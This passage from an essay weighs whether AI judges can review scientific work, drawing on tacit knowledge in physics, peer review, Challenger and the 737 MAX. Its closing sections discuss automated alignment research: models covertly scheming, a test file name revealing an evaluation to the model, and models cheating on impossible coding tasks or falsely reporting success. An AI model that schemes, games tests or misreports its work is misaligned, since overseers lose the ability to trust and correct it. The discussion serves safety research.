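The scores make it hard to tell how much expertise GPT-4o captured, because the experts' own replies scored only about 0.04 points higher than GPT-4o's replies without advice. The scores do reflect something that tutors value, since eight experienced tutors rated 40 of the replies and broadly agreed with the model's ranking. But general web pages on how to correct students worked about as well overall as the extracted advice, which was better only on usefulness.

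The comparison between experts and novices is the most useful part of the method for a judge model. A laboratory that kept its rejected drafts next to the corrected ones could give a model the same kind of material. Cho and colleagues' method also produced readable advice, so an expert could review it and strike out any errors.

### Knowledge that begins as talk

All these methods need a record of what experts did. Collins and Thorne argue that the most recent knowledge in a science usually has no such record. A new idea or technique first circulates in conversation among a small group of people who know and trust each other. Some of it later reaches emails, then papers, and eventually textbooks. Language models learn mainly from these written sources, so on this account they can repeat judgements that a field has settled but have little basis for judging its newest work.

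The sapphire work fits this description. In 1998 the Glasgow group could learn from Checkhov how long to distrust a figure, but there was little in print from which a model could have learned it. Models can now learn about it from Collins's article, because a sociologist happened to be there and wrote it down.

Collins and Thorne accept that models could learn from speech, and even imagine placing one in a community of gravitational-wave physicists, but they see two difficulties. Expert groups control who takes part in their conversations, while a model that learned from everybody's talk would have no such filter. Listening to one group might not be enough either. Collins has spent 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists and can follow their arguments, but he thinks he still lacks something they gained from their general training in physics.

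The first difficulty seems manageable for oversight. A laboratory could record its meetings, with everyone's consent, and give a judge only those recordings. They would capture people rejecting a result and perhaps explaining why, but not what people communicated with a look or by reaching to adjust a clamp.

### A goat after the apocalypse

Collins and Thorne tested their argument with a variation on the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a contestant chooses one of three boxes. One holds a car and the other two hold goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another box to reveal a goat and lets the contestant switch. The contestant should switch, because the first choice had a one in three chance of being right, which leaves a two in three chance that the car is in the remaining box.

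In 2023 the writer Colin Fraser asked ChatGPT about a version of the Monty Hall problem with glass doors. It recommended switching, even though the contestant could see the car. Later versions of ChatGPT got this right. Collins and Thorne suspected that those versions had learned the answer from discussions of Fraser's article, so they invented a variant in which the survivors of an apocalypse play the game. They asked whether the contestant should switch, without mentioning that a goat might now be worth more than a car. A contestant who wants a goat should keep the box they chose first, which has a two in three chance of containing one.

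In late April 2025 they put the question to 20 models, and all 20 recommended switching to win the car. They also received 14 replies from people. They rejected two for giving no reason and two more because the respondents had got stuck disputing the original problem. The remaining ten respondents all considered that the contestant might prefer a goat, and one suggested taking the goat that the host had just revealed.

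This difference is too large to be due to chance. Even if none of the four rejected people had thought of the goat, the result would be ten out of 14 against none out of 20. But the 20 models were not independent tests, since 14 came from four companies. The conditions also differed, because Collins and Thorne had explained the original problem to the people just before asking the new question. That would make anyone wonder why the new question included an apocalypse. A model that saw only the new question could reasonably assume that the contestant still wanted the car, as in every other version.

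A single puzzle is also weak evidence for a claim about all new questions, and Collins himself had found a counterexample. He tried a version with closed doors in which the goats defecated on their way into the boxes, leaving a clue to where they were. ChatGPT handled it perfectly, and Collins and Thorne say that how it did so "remains a puzzle".

They expected models to solve the apocalypse version within a year or two of publication, because by then people would have written about it. This makes it hard to learn much by asking the same question again. If a newer model mentions the value of goats, it may be reasoning better or may have been trained on their article. A fair repeat would use many puzzles that had never been online and give people and models the same introduction.

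All the models in that test are now old. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones on 544 questions that people find easy. The best five answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8 per cent when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and closely related versions of a question. Most of the remaining mistakes involved reading images. So the best models still occasionally get simple questions wrong, but they no longer fail them as a group, as the 20 models did on the goat question.

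### When there is a proof to check

Collins and Thorne conclude that models fail as soon as people ask kinds of questions that nobody has written about. Mathematical work from 2026 is strong evidence against this. Kelly and colleagues mention computer-checked, AI-assisted progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and a reported formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis in the proof-checking language Lean. Models learned a great deal from earlier mathematics, as mathematicians do, but they could not have copied new results like the one on Navier–Stokes from the written record.

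Collins and Thorne do allow that machines can contribute to what they call hypernormal science, where everyone agrees on the methods and progress means solving a long series of set puzzles. Mathematics arguably fits, since mathematicians agree on what counts as a valid step. But Collins and Thorne also reason that any field where computers produce new knowledge must be close to hypernormal. If every success by a machine shows that the field was close to hypernormal, no success can count against their theory.

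Success at proofs supports only a narrower version of their claim, that models can go beyond the written record. It doesn't show that they can make judgements like a physicist's decision that a crystal needs another week of measurements. A model looking for a proof can make thousands of attempts, and a proof checker will reject the bad ones, so nobody has to know in advance what the right proof looks like. The physicist has no such checker. People may not find out whether the decision was right until much later, if they ever do.

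### Measuring research judgement

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well models judge what to do next in a project. It uses eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing the data for training a language model. The model under test designed the experiments and drew conclusions, while another AI model wrote and ran the code. At least two human experts attempted each problem with the same coding help, and their best attempt was the standard for comparison.

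Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one powerful processor. The measure of judgement is how much less computing a model needs than the expert to reach the same score:

multiplier = expert's computing time / model's computing time

If the expert needs 40 hours to reach a score and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved a multiplier of 2.3 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

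Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 solutions that models had submitted, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. None of the experts' solutions did either, so the common complaint that models only recombine existing ideas did not distinguish the models from the experts.

The problems gave quick and reliable feedback, which research often doesn't. When the researchers hid the scoring method for four of the problems, two models' multipliers fell by half or slightly more, but with so few problems the fall was not statistically significant. The experts were not tested with the scoring method hidden, so we can't tell whether they would have coped better.

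The transcripts show a norm much like the one at Glasgow. Training the same AI system twice gives slightly different scores because training is partly random. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts measured this variation in their first experiment and later ignored any single improvement smaller than it. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check for it. The model still scored well overall, with an estimated multiplier of about 1.7, although the uncertainty was large. So a model can get good results without following a norm that careful practitioners follow. Now that someone has described the norm, it would be easy to add to a rubric.

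Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested models on its own work, including planning research projects and designing graphics. The models had to gather context and use tools, as staff do. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the models' work by the standards they apply to their colleagues, and report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leading models met about two-thirds of the criteria on average.

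In November 2026 Epoch AI repeated the test with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the staff standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, although the two were about level on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. In research tasks the models tended to rely on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings.

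The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. This is worrying for oversight, because a judge with this preference could approve work that resembles its own and mark down an expert's. Epoch AI is one small organisation grading tasks from its own office, so its standard may not be typical. It had also written down its grading criteria, so the test shows how far models fall short of a standard that people could largely state.

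TasteVal compares models with experts by results, and Epoch AI compares models with a standard of finished work. A third test, the similarly named *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), asks models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60 per cent of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for a human researcher. The researchers had talked through their disagreements before settling their scores, so the model was trying to predict preferences formed partly in conversation, which is the situation Collins and Thorne describe.

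### Agreeing with experts and being right

A judge trained on experts' verdicts learns to predict what they would reject. This is useful when the experts are right, but the judge does not learn to recognize when they are wrong.

Suppose that reviewers wrongly reject 10 per cent of sound papers from famous laboratories and 30 per cent of sound papers from unknown ones. Of 500 sound papers from each group, they would reject 50 and 150. A judge that predicted their decisions perfectly would be 100 per cent accurate by the usual measure, and would reject the same 200 sound papers. Removing the names would help only if the judge couldn't guess them from the writing. Bao and colleagues point out that researchers at elite institutions know how to frame a paper as a compelling story, so a judge that rewards stories could favour their papers without seeing their names.

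Training on many experts' verdicts removes some mistakes. If three reviewers each make the wrong decision 20 per cent of the time, independently, a majority vote is wrong only about 10 per cent of the time. A judge that learns from thousands of verdicts can benefit in the same way and be more consistent than any one reviewer. But voting will not remove a prejudice that all three reviewers share, such as one against unknown laboratories.

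The training material also affects which norm the judge learns. If Bao and colleagues are right, a judge trained on reviewers' comments would learn to talk about rigour, and one trained on their scores would learn to reward storytelling. A judge trained on both might reward storytelling and give rigour as the reason, as some reviewers apparently do.

Experts' verdicts also change. In the early 1970s many physicists thought Weber's claim was worth following up, but by 1975 almost none did. A judge trained on these verdicts would have passed or dismissed his work depending on whether they were the earlier or later ones. In either case, it would not have needed to detect the four-hour error in his clocks, which existed regardless of anyone's opinion of the experiment.

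Testing whether a judge recognises bad work requires comparing its flags with something other than more expert verdicts. For some faults, researchers can repeat an experiment, plant a known error, or wait to see whether a result holds up. When no such check exists, agreement with experts may be the best available evidence, but an overseer should then describe the judge as a predictor of experts' opinions.

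### Too few examples

Serious violations may be rare, which leaves a judge with little to learn from. Suppose one paper in 1,000 breaks a norm. A collection of 20,000 papers then contains about 20 examples. If reviewers notice the violation only one time in ten, they reject two of these papers for it and let the other 18 through. Training on their decisions would mostly teach the judge that the violation is acceptable.

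Watermarks are also more likely when there are few examples. Suppose a judge has four papers that broke a norm and four that did not, and could use any of 1,000 irrelevant features, each present or absent in each paper as if by coin toss. On average, about eight of these features would separate the two groups perfectly. With ten papers of each kind, the chance that any feature would do so is only about 1 in 500.

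Experts can produce more examples of violations on purpose. A physicist could take the complete logs of 51 good sapphire measurements and cut each one off after the first morning. The physicist would not have to say how many runs are enough, only to make versions that no careful colleague would accept. The judge might learn an accidental feature of these examples instead of the norm, such as every shortened log ending at noon, so someone should also test it on unintentional violations. Experts also can fake only the violations they have thought of. Before anyone knew that the length of the laser's lead mattered, nobody would have made examples with long leads.

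## Does a reviewer need hands-on experience?

Journals often send papers to reviewers who have never used the methods involved. These reviewers usually work in a neighbouring speciality and judge the unfamiliar parts from what they have read and heard. If they can do this well, an AI judge may not need laboratory experience either.

### Doing the work and talking about it

Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, which is fluency in the field's language and judgements. A person gains interactional expertise by talking with practitioners and can have it without being able to do the work. Collins had interactional expertise in gravitational-wave physics. He could discuss the subject with physicists over lunch, but he could not do a calculation or help to build the apparatus.

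Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, argue that long immersion in practitioners' talk can give an outsider an understanding as good as a practitioner's for making technical judgements. Talk alone won't teach a physical skill, such as hitting a forehand in tennis. Their "strong interactional hypothesis" is that no test using language alone could tell a fully immersed outsider from a practitioner. They call this a bold conjecture that may be wrong. In 2007 they began testing it on blind people who pretended to be sighted. They expected to find the point where it failed and were surprised not to find one.

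Their best argument comes from the division of labour. Collins (2020) points out in *Interactional Imogen* that each specialist in a large project practises one speciality, or perhaps two, and has to understand the others through conversation. Without that understanding, the specialists could not coordinate their work. Collins and Evans conclude that peer review and assessing grant applications would also be impossible without interactional expertise.

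But reviewers usually have hands-on experience of some kind. So do the directors of large scientific projects, who make technical decisions about sciences to which they have never contributed research. According to a summary in Cardiff University's *Publications*, Collins and the LIGO project's manager, Gary Sanders, explain the directors' ability to do this partly by "referred expertise", meaning experience that carries over from other work. A reviewer who has never hung a sapphire crystal may still have spent months tracking down a fault in some other apparatus. An AI judge has not, so the fact that peer review works at all doesn't show that talk alone is enough to make a competent judge.

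Hands-on experience is no guarantee either. Bob Harrison, who wrote a paper with Collins about building lasers, had enormous difficulty building a second TEA laser, even though the working one he had built himself was across the laboratory. Despite his contributory expertise, he could not immediately tell what was wrong.

### A sociologist passes as a physicist

In 2000 Collins argued with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, about whether a 40-metre prototype had taught physicists enough to build detectors four kilometres long. Barish said that the prototype had already reduced noise to the required level, and that the extra length would provide the remaining improvement. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, which the large detectors needed to get enough light. It had not, and Barish agreed that adding it could introduce new noise. He expected this noise to be hard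 to remove but not a fundamental obstacle, and LIGO eventually detected gravitational waves.

Collins had found a gap between the evidence and the claim, and finding such gaps is much of a reviewer's job. But he had based his case on a disaffected LIGO scientist's arguments, so it is hard to tell how much of the objection was his own. Another time, he tried to work out some principles of data analysis for himself and got into a heated disagreement with the physicists. He and Evans later called that attempt futile and perhaps misguided.

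*An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes a later, more formal test. A gravitational-wave physicist wrote seven technical questions, and a second gravitational-wave physicist and Collins each answered them. Nine other physicists in the field then read both sets of answers, knowing that one set came from Collins. Seven could not tell which set was his, and the other two mistook his answers for the physicist's.

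The two wrong choices mean little by themselves, since two people guessing at random would both be wrong a quarter of the time. The seven who could not decide are better evidence, although "I can't tell" is also an easy answer for a busy person. Collins was compared with only one real physicist, and his task would have been easier if that person's answers were unusually clumsy or informal.

The organisers had also ruled out some ways of catching Collins. They banned mathematical questions and personal ones, such as who had supervised his doctorate, and edited out obvious signs of style, so the judges had to concentrate on the substance of the answers. Those rules were reasonable for a test of technical understanding, but a reviewer may well need to check a derivation. Collins has argued elsewhere that mathematics is less central to understanding physics than people often say. An AI judge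 would have almost the opposite strengths to his, since models are now very good at mathematics but have no experience of being among physicists.

Passing the test shows that someone who doesn't practise a science can learn to explain it as a practitioner would. It doesn't show that this person would notice a botched measurement, because the test included no apparatus or readings. It also doesn't show that Collins learned everything from talk, because by then he had spent nearly ten years in close contact with the field, visiting its laboratories as well as its conferences. Collins and Evans acknowledge that it is rarely possible to show that a person's understanding came only from language.

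### Marking other people's answers

Collins took a second test in 2015, after several years of much less contact with the field. This test is more relevant to reviewing than the first because people also marked each other's answers. Nine people answered eight new questions, and markers received all 72 answers in random order. They scored each answer from one ("does not know" the physics) to four ("knows" it), so a person's total could range from 8 to 32. The table gives the average totals.

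| Who answered | Marked by four gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by two social scientists familiar with Collins's work | Marked by two other social scientists | Marked by Collins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| Three astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| Two social scientists familiar with Collins's work | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |
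| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |

The physicists gave their fellow specialists eight points more than they gave the astronomers. Collins marked more harshly, but he separated the two groups by ten points. The social scientists who did not know his work separated them by only two points. On this evidence, years of conversation had taught Collins to recognise a good answer about as well as the practitioners could.

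The astronomers' low scores cast some doubt on peer review. All three worked in the same department as the specialists and practised a related science. The one who did best had attended seminars on gravitational waves and read papers about them for peer-review committees. Yet when the specialists marked the answers, the three astronomers averaged only two points more than the social scientists who knew Collins's work. We can't learn much about reviewers in general from three people and eight questions, but in this test contact with the specialists mattered more than doing research in a neighbouring field.

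Collins marked his own answers five points higher than the physicists' answers, while the physicists marked physicists' answers two points higher than his. He recognised only two of his own answers after four months, which partly excuses him. When he reviewed the low marks he had given the physicists, he found he had misunderstood two of their answers because his knowledge was out of date.

One of those answers was about why a future detector should go underground. Collins thought the main reason was that wind changes the density of the air, which slightly changes the gravitational pull on the mirrors, and a shallow tunnel would deal with that. He had been sure that the physicists were all wrong, but his answer would have been right only ten years earlier. By 2015 they were more concerned about tiny ripples in the ground, which would require a much deeper tunnel.

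An AI judge that relied on older training data could make the same mistake with the same confidence. But Collins quotes a review article from 2000 that gives the old explanation and one from 2011 that gives the new one. A judge that searched the recent literature could correct the mistake without talking to anyone.

Developers could test a judge model the same way, by mixing practitioners' answers with those of well-read outsiders and measuring how much the model's marks differ between the two groups. They would learn little from the average mark, because the least expert markers in Collins's test gave plausible totals to everyone and could hardly tell the groups apart.

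### How much body does a speaker need?

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued from the 1960s that computers must have bodies to be intelligent. Douglas Lenat, an AI researcher, replied with the case of Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She was blind and severely disabled from birth but had become completely fluent through conversation. Collins sided with Lenat on this point. He thought a community needs bodies to develop its practices and the language that goes with them, but a person can learn that language without taking part in the practices.

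Experiments by the Cardiff group support him. Colour-blind people, who have heard others talk about colour all their lives, could pass in conversation as people who see colours normally. People without perfect pitch could not pass as people who have it, probably because few of them had spent much time with anyone who does. So for passing in conversation, hearing people talk about an ability seems to matter more than having it. But a colour-blind chemist who talks well about red and green may still be unable to say which flask has turned red.

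*Response to Selinger on Dreyfus* (Collins, 2008) quotes Dreyfus making much the same point about surgery. Dreyfus says that mastering surgeons' talk is not enough to understand surgery. A person must also be able to distinguish thousands of cuts and choose the right one for the situation. Collins answers that a person could speak fluently about the purpose of all those cuts without being able to tell them apart by sight.

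That answer may save Collins's theory of language, but by his own account talk doesn't teach a reviewer to recognise the cuts in an operation. A reviewer who watches the operation needs that skill, though one who reads a report of it may need only to understand what each cut was for.

Dreyfus, by contrast, requires too much hands-on experience. According to Collins, his position implied that nobody could be a good sports coach without having played at the highest level. Most peer reviewers would fail the same requirement. Recognising a surgical cut is also a different ability from making one. A person might learn to recognise cuts by watching many operations with a surgeon who comments on them, and a model with access to video might too.

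The philosopher Evan Selinger objected to Collins on other grounds. In *On interactional expertise*, Selinger and Mix (2004) argue that Collins misunderstands embodiment and too readily puts activists, critics, journalists and sociologists on the same level. Selinger later challenged Collins to show how something without a body could become fluent in any language. Madeleine could not use her body much, but she had one, with a front and a back and a sense of being moved. In *Collins's incorrect depiction of Dreyfus's critique of artificial intelligence*, Selinger (2008) adds that Dreyfus was not criticising every possible form of AI. On that reading, Dreyfus's argument applied to the rule-based programs of his time and may not apply to a modern neural network.

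Collins now accepts that Madeleine's case is less decisive than he once thought, because she had a human brain, which had evolved along with human bodies, and a computer starts without such a brain. He leaves it open whether a machine would also need a "generalized body" that can sense movement and gravity. Engineers could fit the machine with sensors for these, but he expects some philosophers to deny that the sensors count as senses.

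Language models have largely answered Selinger's challenge for written language. They write fluently about surgery and tennis, having learned from text by people who have bodies. This fits Collins's view that a community's language carries an understanding of its practices. Collins and Thorne describe the success of these models as a triumph for the sociology of knowledge, because neural networks come closer than earlier programs to being embedded in human society. Collins and Thorne consider the embedding incomplete, partly because models miss what experts say aloud but don't write down.

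None of this means that a fluent model can review laboratory work. The practical problem for a reviewer without a body is that it can't judge what it can't perceive. For some kinds of work, a camera would solve this.

### Watching the work

*Building Egocentric Procedural AI Assistant* (2025) tested how well models follow a procedure filmed from the point of view of the person doing it. It compared general video models and two purpose-built assistants on four collections of recordings. Three of these tested whether the models could detect errors, and two of those three show people preparing food and drinks. The researchers gave the models no extra training but worded the questions to help them look for errors. They concluded that popular models had substantial room for improvement. Cooking is a reasonable stand-in for following a protocol, but these models are about a year old, and the results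 are weak evidence of what newer ones could do at a laboratory bench.

*LabInstruct* (2026) tests whether models can make instructional videos of laboratory procedures, not whether they can check them. Eight leading models often got the scene and objects right but omitted, reordered or obscured required actions. Longer procedures were harder, and the models often failed to complete them. These failures don't show that models would be poor checkers, since a model might be better at spotting a missing step than at including every step in a video it generates. But a video can evidently look like competent laboratory work and still get the procedure wrong. The results are also a reason not to treat a submitted video as proof that the work took place.

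Comparing a video with a written protocol would catch violations of written norms, but to catch violations of unwritten ones, the judge has to notice something the protocol doesn't mention. In the breast-cancer experiments, a camera would have recorded the stirring, and perhaps the number on the dial. A judge that shared the two laboratories' assumptions would still have ignored the speed, as they did, but one that compared their videos without those assumptions might have found the difference on the first day.

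A reviewer sometimes cannot see the important part of the work. Collins and two colleagues studied a veterinary surgeon who was trying to remove a ferret's uterus and could not find it. He repeated his search six times, then gave up and closed the wound. From this they drew a rule of thumb for novices that about six searches are enough. A judge watching a video could count the searches and apply the rule, but careless searches would also satisfy it. The judge would find it much harder to tell whether the surgeon had felt in the right places each time.

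Researchers could test whether a reviewer needs hands-on experience by filming sound and faulty runs of the same procedure. Practitioners, fluent outsiders like Collins, and models would then classify each run as sound or faulty without knowing its results. If the outsiders did as well as the practitioners, reviewers would not need hands-on experience to catch faults of that kind. If both groups of people did well and the models did badly, the models' problem would be perception or training rather than a lack of hands-on experience.

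### Which failures need which kind of access?

This table sorts failures by the least access a judge would need to detect them. The examples come from cases in this and earlier sections, and the equipment suggestions are inferences from those cases.

| What the judge needs | Example of a failure | Could equipment supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| The text | A paper reports an average that no set of whole-number ratings could produce | The judge needs no equipment |
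| The trace | Six sapphire runs agree, but all used the same wire | Yes, if the log includes the wire as well as the readings |
| Sight of the work | A laser's capacitor stands on the bench, so its lead is too long | A camera would show it, but the judge also has to know that length matters |
| Touch | A clamp grips the crystal's thread too loosely, or cuts into it | Possibly a force gauge, once somebody has found the right force |
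| Membership of the group | A well-written paper comes from someone whose claims the field no longer believes | No sensor would help, though records of past disputes might |

A failure can change category as people learn more. Once physicists understood why the laser's lead mattered, they could state its length in an article, and a reviewer could then catch the failure by reading instead of having to see the laser.

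Sensors look most useful for replacing touch, but this is also where the evidence here is thinnest. The Glasgow physicists judged grease and clamping by eye and by feel. To replace that judgment with a gauge, someone would have to measure the force on the thread in many good and bad runs, then check whether the readings predicted the crystal's *Q* with a new thread and a new operator. The sapphire study doesn't rule out such a gauge, but it doesn't test one. The right force might also depend on the thread, so a single limit could reject good work.

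The equipment doesn't have to imitate the person. Rodrigo Ribeiro and Collins examined the claim that a home bread-making machine contains a master baker's tacit knowledge. They made bread with and without the machine and concluded that it mimics only a few of the baker's actions and works because its users make up for what it can't do. A laboratory could do something similar by replacing a hand-tightened clamp with one that closes to a set force. The judge could then check a number without being taught what a good clamp feels like.

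Sensors also make errors. Collins and Evans described this problem in Hawk-Eye, the camera system that reconstructs a ball's path in tennis and cricket. Viewers can easily mistake its animation for exactly what happened, because the display doesn't make the measurement error obvious. They suggested showing a confidence level with each reconstruction. An AI judge that reports a clamping force should do the same, especially when the reading is close to the limit.

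The failures hardest to catch with tools are those that only members of a field can recognize. In 1996 Joseph Weber published a paper claiming a correlation between bursts of gamma rays and the gravitational waves he believed he had found. Collins asked around the field and found that nobody else had read it. The paper looked respectable, but Weber had lost so much credibility that physicists did not treat it as a contribution. In 2015 the software that screens submissions to the main physics preprint server found nothing unusual about it.

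A current language model might do better than that software, since Weber's story is now in several books. It would have more trouble with people whose reputations nobody has written down. When LIGO's first detection arrived in September 2015, Collins saved 104 emails from the first two days, written by 45 people. He roughly knew 20 of them, and thought that a few years earlier he would have known about 40. He could repair gaps in his technical knowledge with a few questions, but he would have needed years to learn how seriously to take each person. When he called one argument very weird, a physicist replied that it was "perhaps not so weird considering it was from" the person who had made it.

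Someone who doesn't know whom a field believes can do serious harm. Martin Weinel studied South African president Thabo Mbeki's decision to keep the drug AZT out of public programmes to prevent mothers from passing HIV to their babies. Mbeki had read scientific papers on the drug's toxicity. Mainstream scientists accepted that AZT reduced transmission, and only a few mavericks claimed that its risks far outweighed its benefits. Weinel argues that reading the papers was not enough to judge such a dispute, and that the decision had tragic consequences for tens of thousands of babies.

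In that case, though, the field's view was also in print, so Mbeki could have learned it without joining a laboratory. An AI judge that read widely would have found the clinical evidence as well as the dissenting papers. It would need the insiders' knowledge more in a new dispute, when there is little evidence and scientists have not yet written down their opinions of each other.

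## What would automated review of AI safety work miss?

AI companies publish evidence that their models are safe, and increasingly use AI to produce and check it. A mistake in that evidence could do far more harm than a wrong measurement of a sapphire crystal. Engineers in spaceflight and aviation have also had to decide whether a dangerous machine was safe before anyone could test it fully. The two industries treated their experts' unwritten judgement in nearly opposite ways.

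### An objection without numbers

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch *Challenger* the next morning. They feared that freezing overnight temperatures would stiffen the rubber O-rings sealing the boosters' joints. The sociologist Diane Vaughan reconstructs the argument in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996).

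On the coldest launch so far, at 53°F (12°C), hot gas had leaked past a ring and left soot. NASA's managers pointed out that this had also happened at 75°F. Roger Boisjoly, who had inspected the joint from the cold launch, answered that the soot there was much blacker, so the leak had been worse. When the managers asked him to put his concern into numbers, he could say only that the cold was "away from goodness". Thiokol's managers talked it over in private and withdrew their advice not to launch. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard.

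In Vaughan's account, the managers were following NASA's norms. Launch reviews accepted measurements and calculations but not an engineer's feeling, and Thiokol's engineers had worked to that standard for years. It usually served them well by weeding out weak arguments, and that evening it exposed a real gap in the engineers' argument, because the warm launch seemed to contradict it. But a comparison that Boisjoly had made by eye carried no weight under that standard.

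Better numbers existed. Engineers had recovered and examined the boosters from 23 earlier flights. Heat or gas had damaged the O-rings on all four flights with joints at 63°F or colder, but on only three of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is the number of ways to pick four flights from seven, divided by the number of ways to pick four from 23:

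35 / 8,855 ≈ 0.4 per cent

The engineers' charts left out the flights without damage. An automated reviewer with the full flight records could have done this calculation in seconds. If it had only the charts and a rubric that required numbers for every claim, it would have sided with the managers.

### Regulators who relied on the manufacturer's engineers

American rules allow an airliner's critical systems about one catastrophic failure in a billion flying hours. Nobody can show by testing that a system meets this standard. To be 95 per cent confident, testers would need about three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340 years of non-stop flying by 1,000 aircraft. Even the tests that engineers can run need interpretation. For example, they fire dead birds into running jet engines, then disagree about how well this represents a real flock.

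In *Trust and Technology* (2010), John Downer describes how the Federal Aviation Administration authorises manufacturers' engineers to approve designs on its behalf, because its staff can't know the technology as well as they do. The regulator therefore spends much of its effort judging whether these engineers are competent and honest. An engineer who has worked on a system for years can object that a test was too easy without having to cite a rule.

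Airliners have become very safe under this arrangement, though Downer gives much of the credit to manufacturers who change their designs slowly and learn from crashes. The arrangement can fail when a trusted engineer knows about a problem and doesn't report it. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after an automatic system relying on a single faulty sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down. Investigators for the US House of Representatives later reported on a simulator test in which a pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to the system. Boeing employees who acted for the regulator knew about the test but had not told the regulator. A reviewer who checked only the documents the regulator received could not have discovered the test.

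### Errors that honest AI researchers could make

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that a safety assessment could be badly wrong even if nobody hides anything. They examine a plan to have AI agents do alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. Each generation of agents would help people decide whether the next is safe to use. People would base that decision on an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new model is not scheming (covertly pursuing a goal of its own). The researchers assume that the agents doing the research are not scheming either.

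Their argument begins with tasks that have no clear check. Anyone can run a program to see if it works, but people have to judge what an experiment implies. People can reliably judge whether a picture contains a bus, but a safety assessment depends on at least two kinds of judgement that they make badly. First, nobody can safely give a powerful model the chance to do serious harm and see what it does, so researchers use substitutes, such as honesty tests or the behaviour of weaker models, and judge how much those reveal. Second, they have to combine many uncertain results into one estimate.

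Training makes the remaining errors harder to find. If people reward the research they approve of, agents learn to avoid the errors that people notice. Suppose an agent's work contains 80 errors that reviewers each have a 90 per cent chance of catching and 20 that they each have a 10 per cent chance of catching. If training removes the errors that reviewers catch, about eight of the first kind and 18 of the second remain. Reviewers then catch about nine errors instead of 74, so the research seems about eight times better, but they still miss about 17, down from 26.

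Agents may also make mistakes that no person would. In one of Bowkis and colleagues' examples, an agent tests whether a model is scheming and names the test file "scheming_test.py", so the model learns from the name that it is being tested. A human reviewer might read every line of the code without thinking about the file's name.

Finally, the mistakes may be correlated, because the agents share training data and methods. Suppose we start with even odds that a new model is scheming, and ten papers then report evidence that it isn't. If each result is three times as likely from a safe model as from a scheming one, and the papers are independent, the odds against scheming become 3¹⁰, or about 59,000 to one. But if all ten papers rely on the same theory of how models behave, and we still see a one in ten chance that the theory is wrong and the papers provide no evidence, the probability of scheming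 is about 5 per cent. Each paper could be correct given the theory, and a judge that checked them one at a time would find nothing to flag.

Bowkis and colleagues add that agents could produce more research than people have time to read, and eventually arguments that people can't follow. They accept that human research contains errors too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible aether until later experiments corrected them. Alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct an overoptimistic assessment, because people could deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake.

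The paper makes an argument but offers little measurement of how often this would happen. It cites tests in which developers gave models impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 45 per cent of cases, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 per cent. Newer models have replaced both. The figures also include only behaviour that testers detected, but the paper's argument concerns errors that nobody detects.

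### Automating the experiments first

About a year earlier, Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* had made a more hopeful case. The essay divides research by how people can check it. For some work, they only need to see whether a number went up. In what Carlsmith calls normal science, such as physics and biology, they test ideas against experiments or mathematics. In conceptual research, such as philosophy, they can only think and argue, and they often still disagree.

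Carlsmith counts much of alignment research as normal science. Researchers can train a model to misbehave and test whether their methods detect it, and they can repeat such experiments far faster than a biologist can grow cells. Scientists have a good record of judging this kind of work, and companies have strong commercial reasons to automate it well. Carlsmith would therefore automate the experiments first, then use large amounts of this automated research to find better ways of checking conceptual work.

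Researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether people find more of them with AI help. They could also withhold recent results in string theory from a model, then test whether physicists from other specialities can use the model to reach the right answers.

Carlsmith also recommends evaluating both the research and the process that produced it. A detailed, consistent alibi is good evidence from an ordinary suspect, who would struggle to invent one, but it would be poor evidence from a superintelligence. Likewise, we can trust a colleague's paper more if we know they were trying to get it right, and we often don't know that about an AI.

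The two positions overlap. Carlsmith accepts that a safety case, the argument that a system is safe enough to use, is partly conceptual because somebody has to fit the evidence together. Bowkis and colleagues accept that experiments are easier to check than conclusions, and they also propose testing reviewers on problems with known answers. They disagree mainly about how cleanly experiments can be separated from judgement. Bowkis and colleagues point out that an agent looking for bad behaviour in a model has to choose which behaviours to look for, build a situation that might produce them and interpret what happens.

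Sapphire measurements were normal science too, and physicists outside Moscow found their own mistake partly because a Moscow group had published a better figure. When a safety evaluation misses a dangerous ability, there may be no better result to compare it with. Carlsmith's order of work still makes sense, because automating the experiments first is better than automating everything at once. But if AI agents did the experiments well, that would be weak evidence that they can be trusted to judge when enough experiments have been done.

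### A model that seems unable

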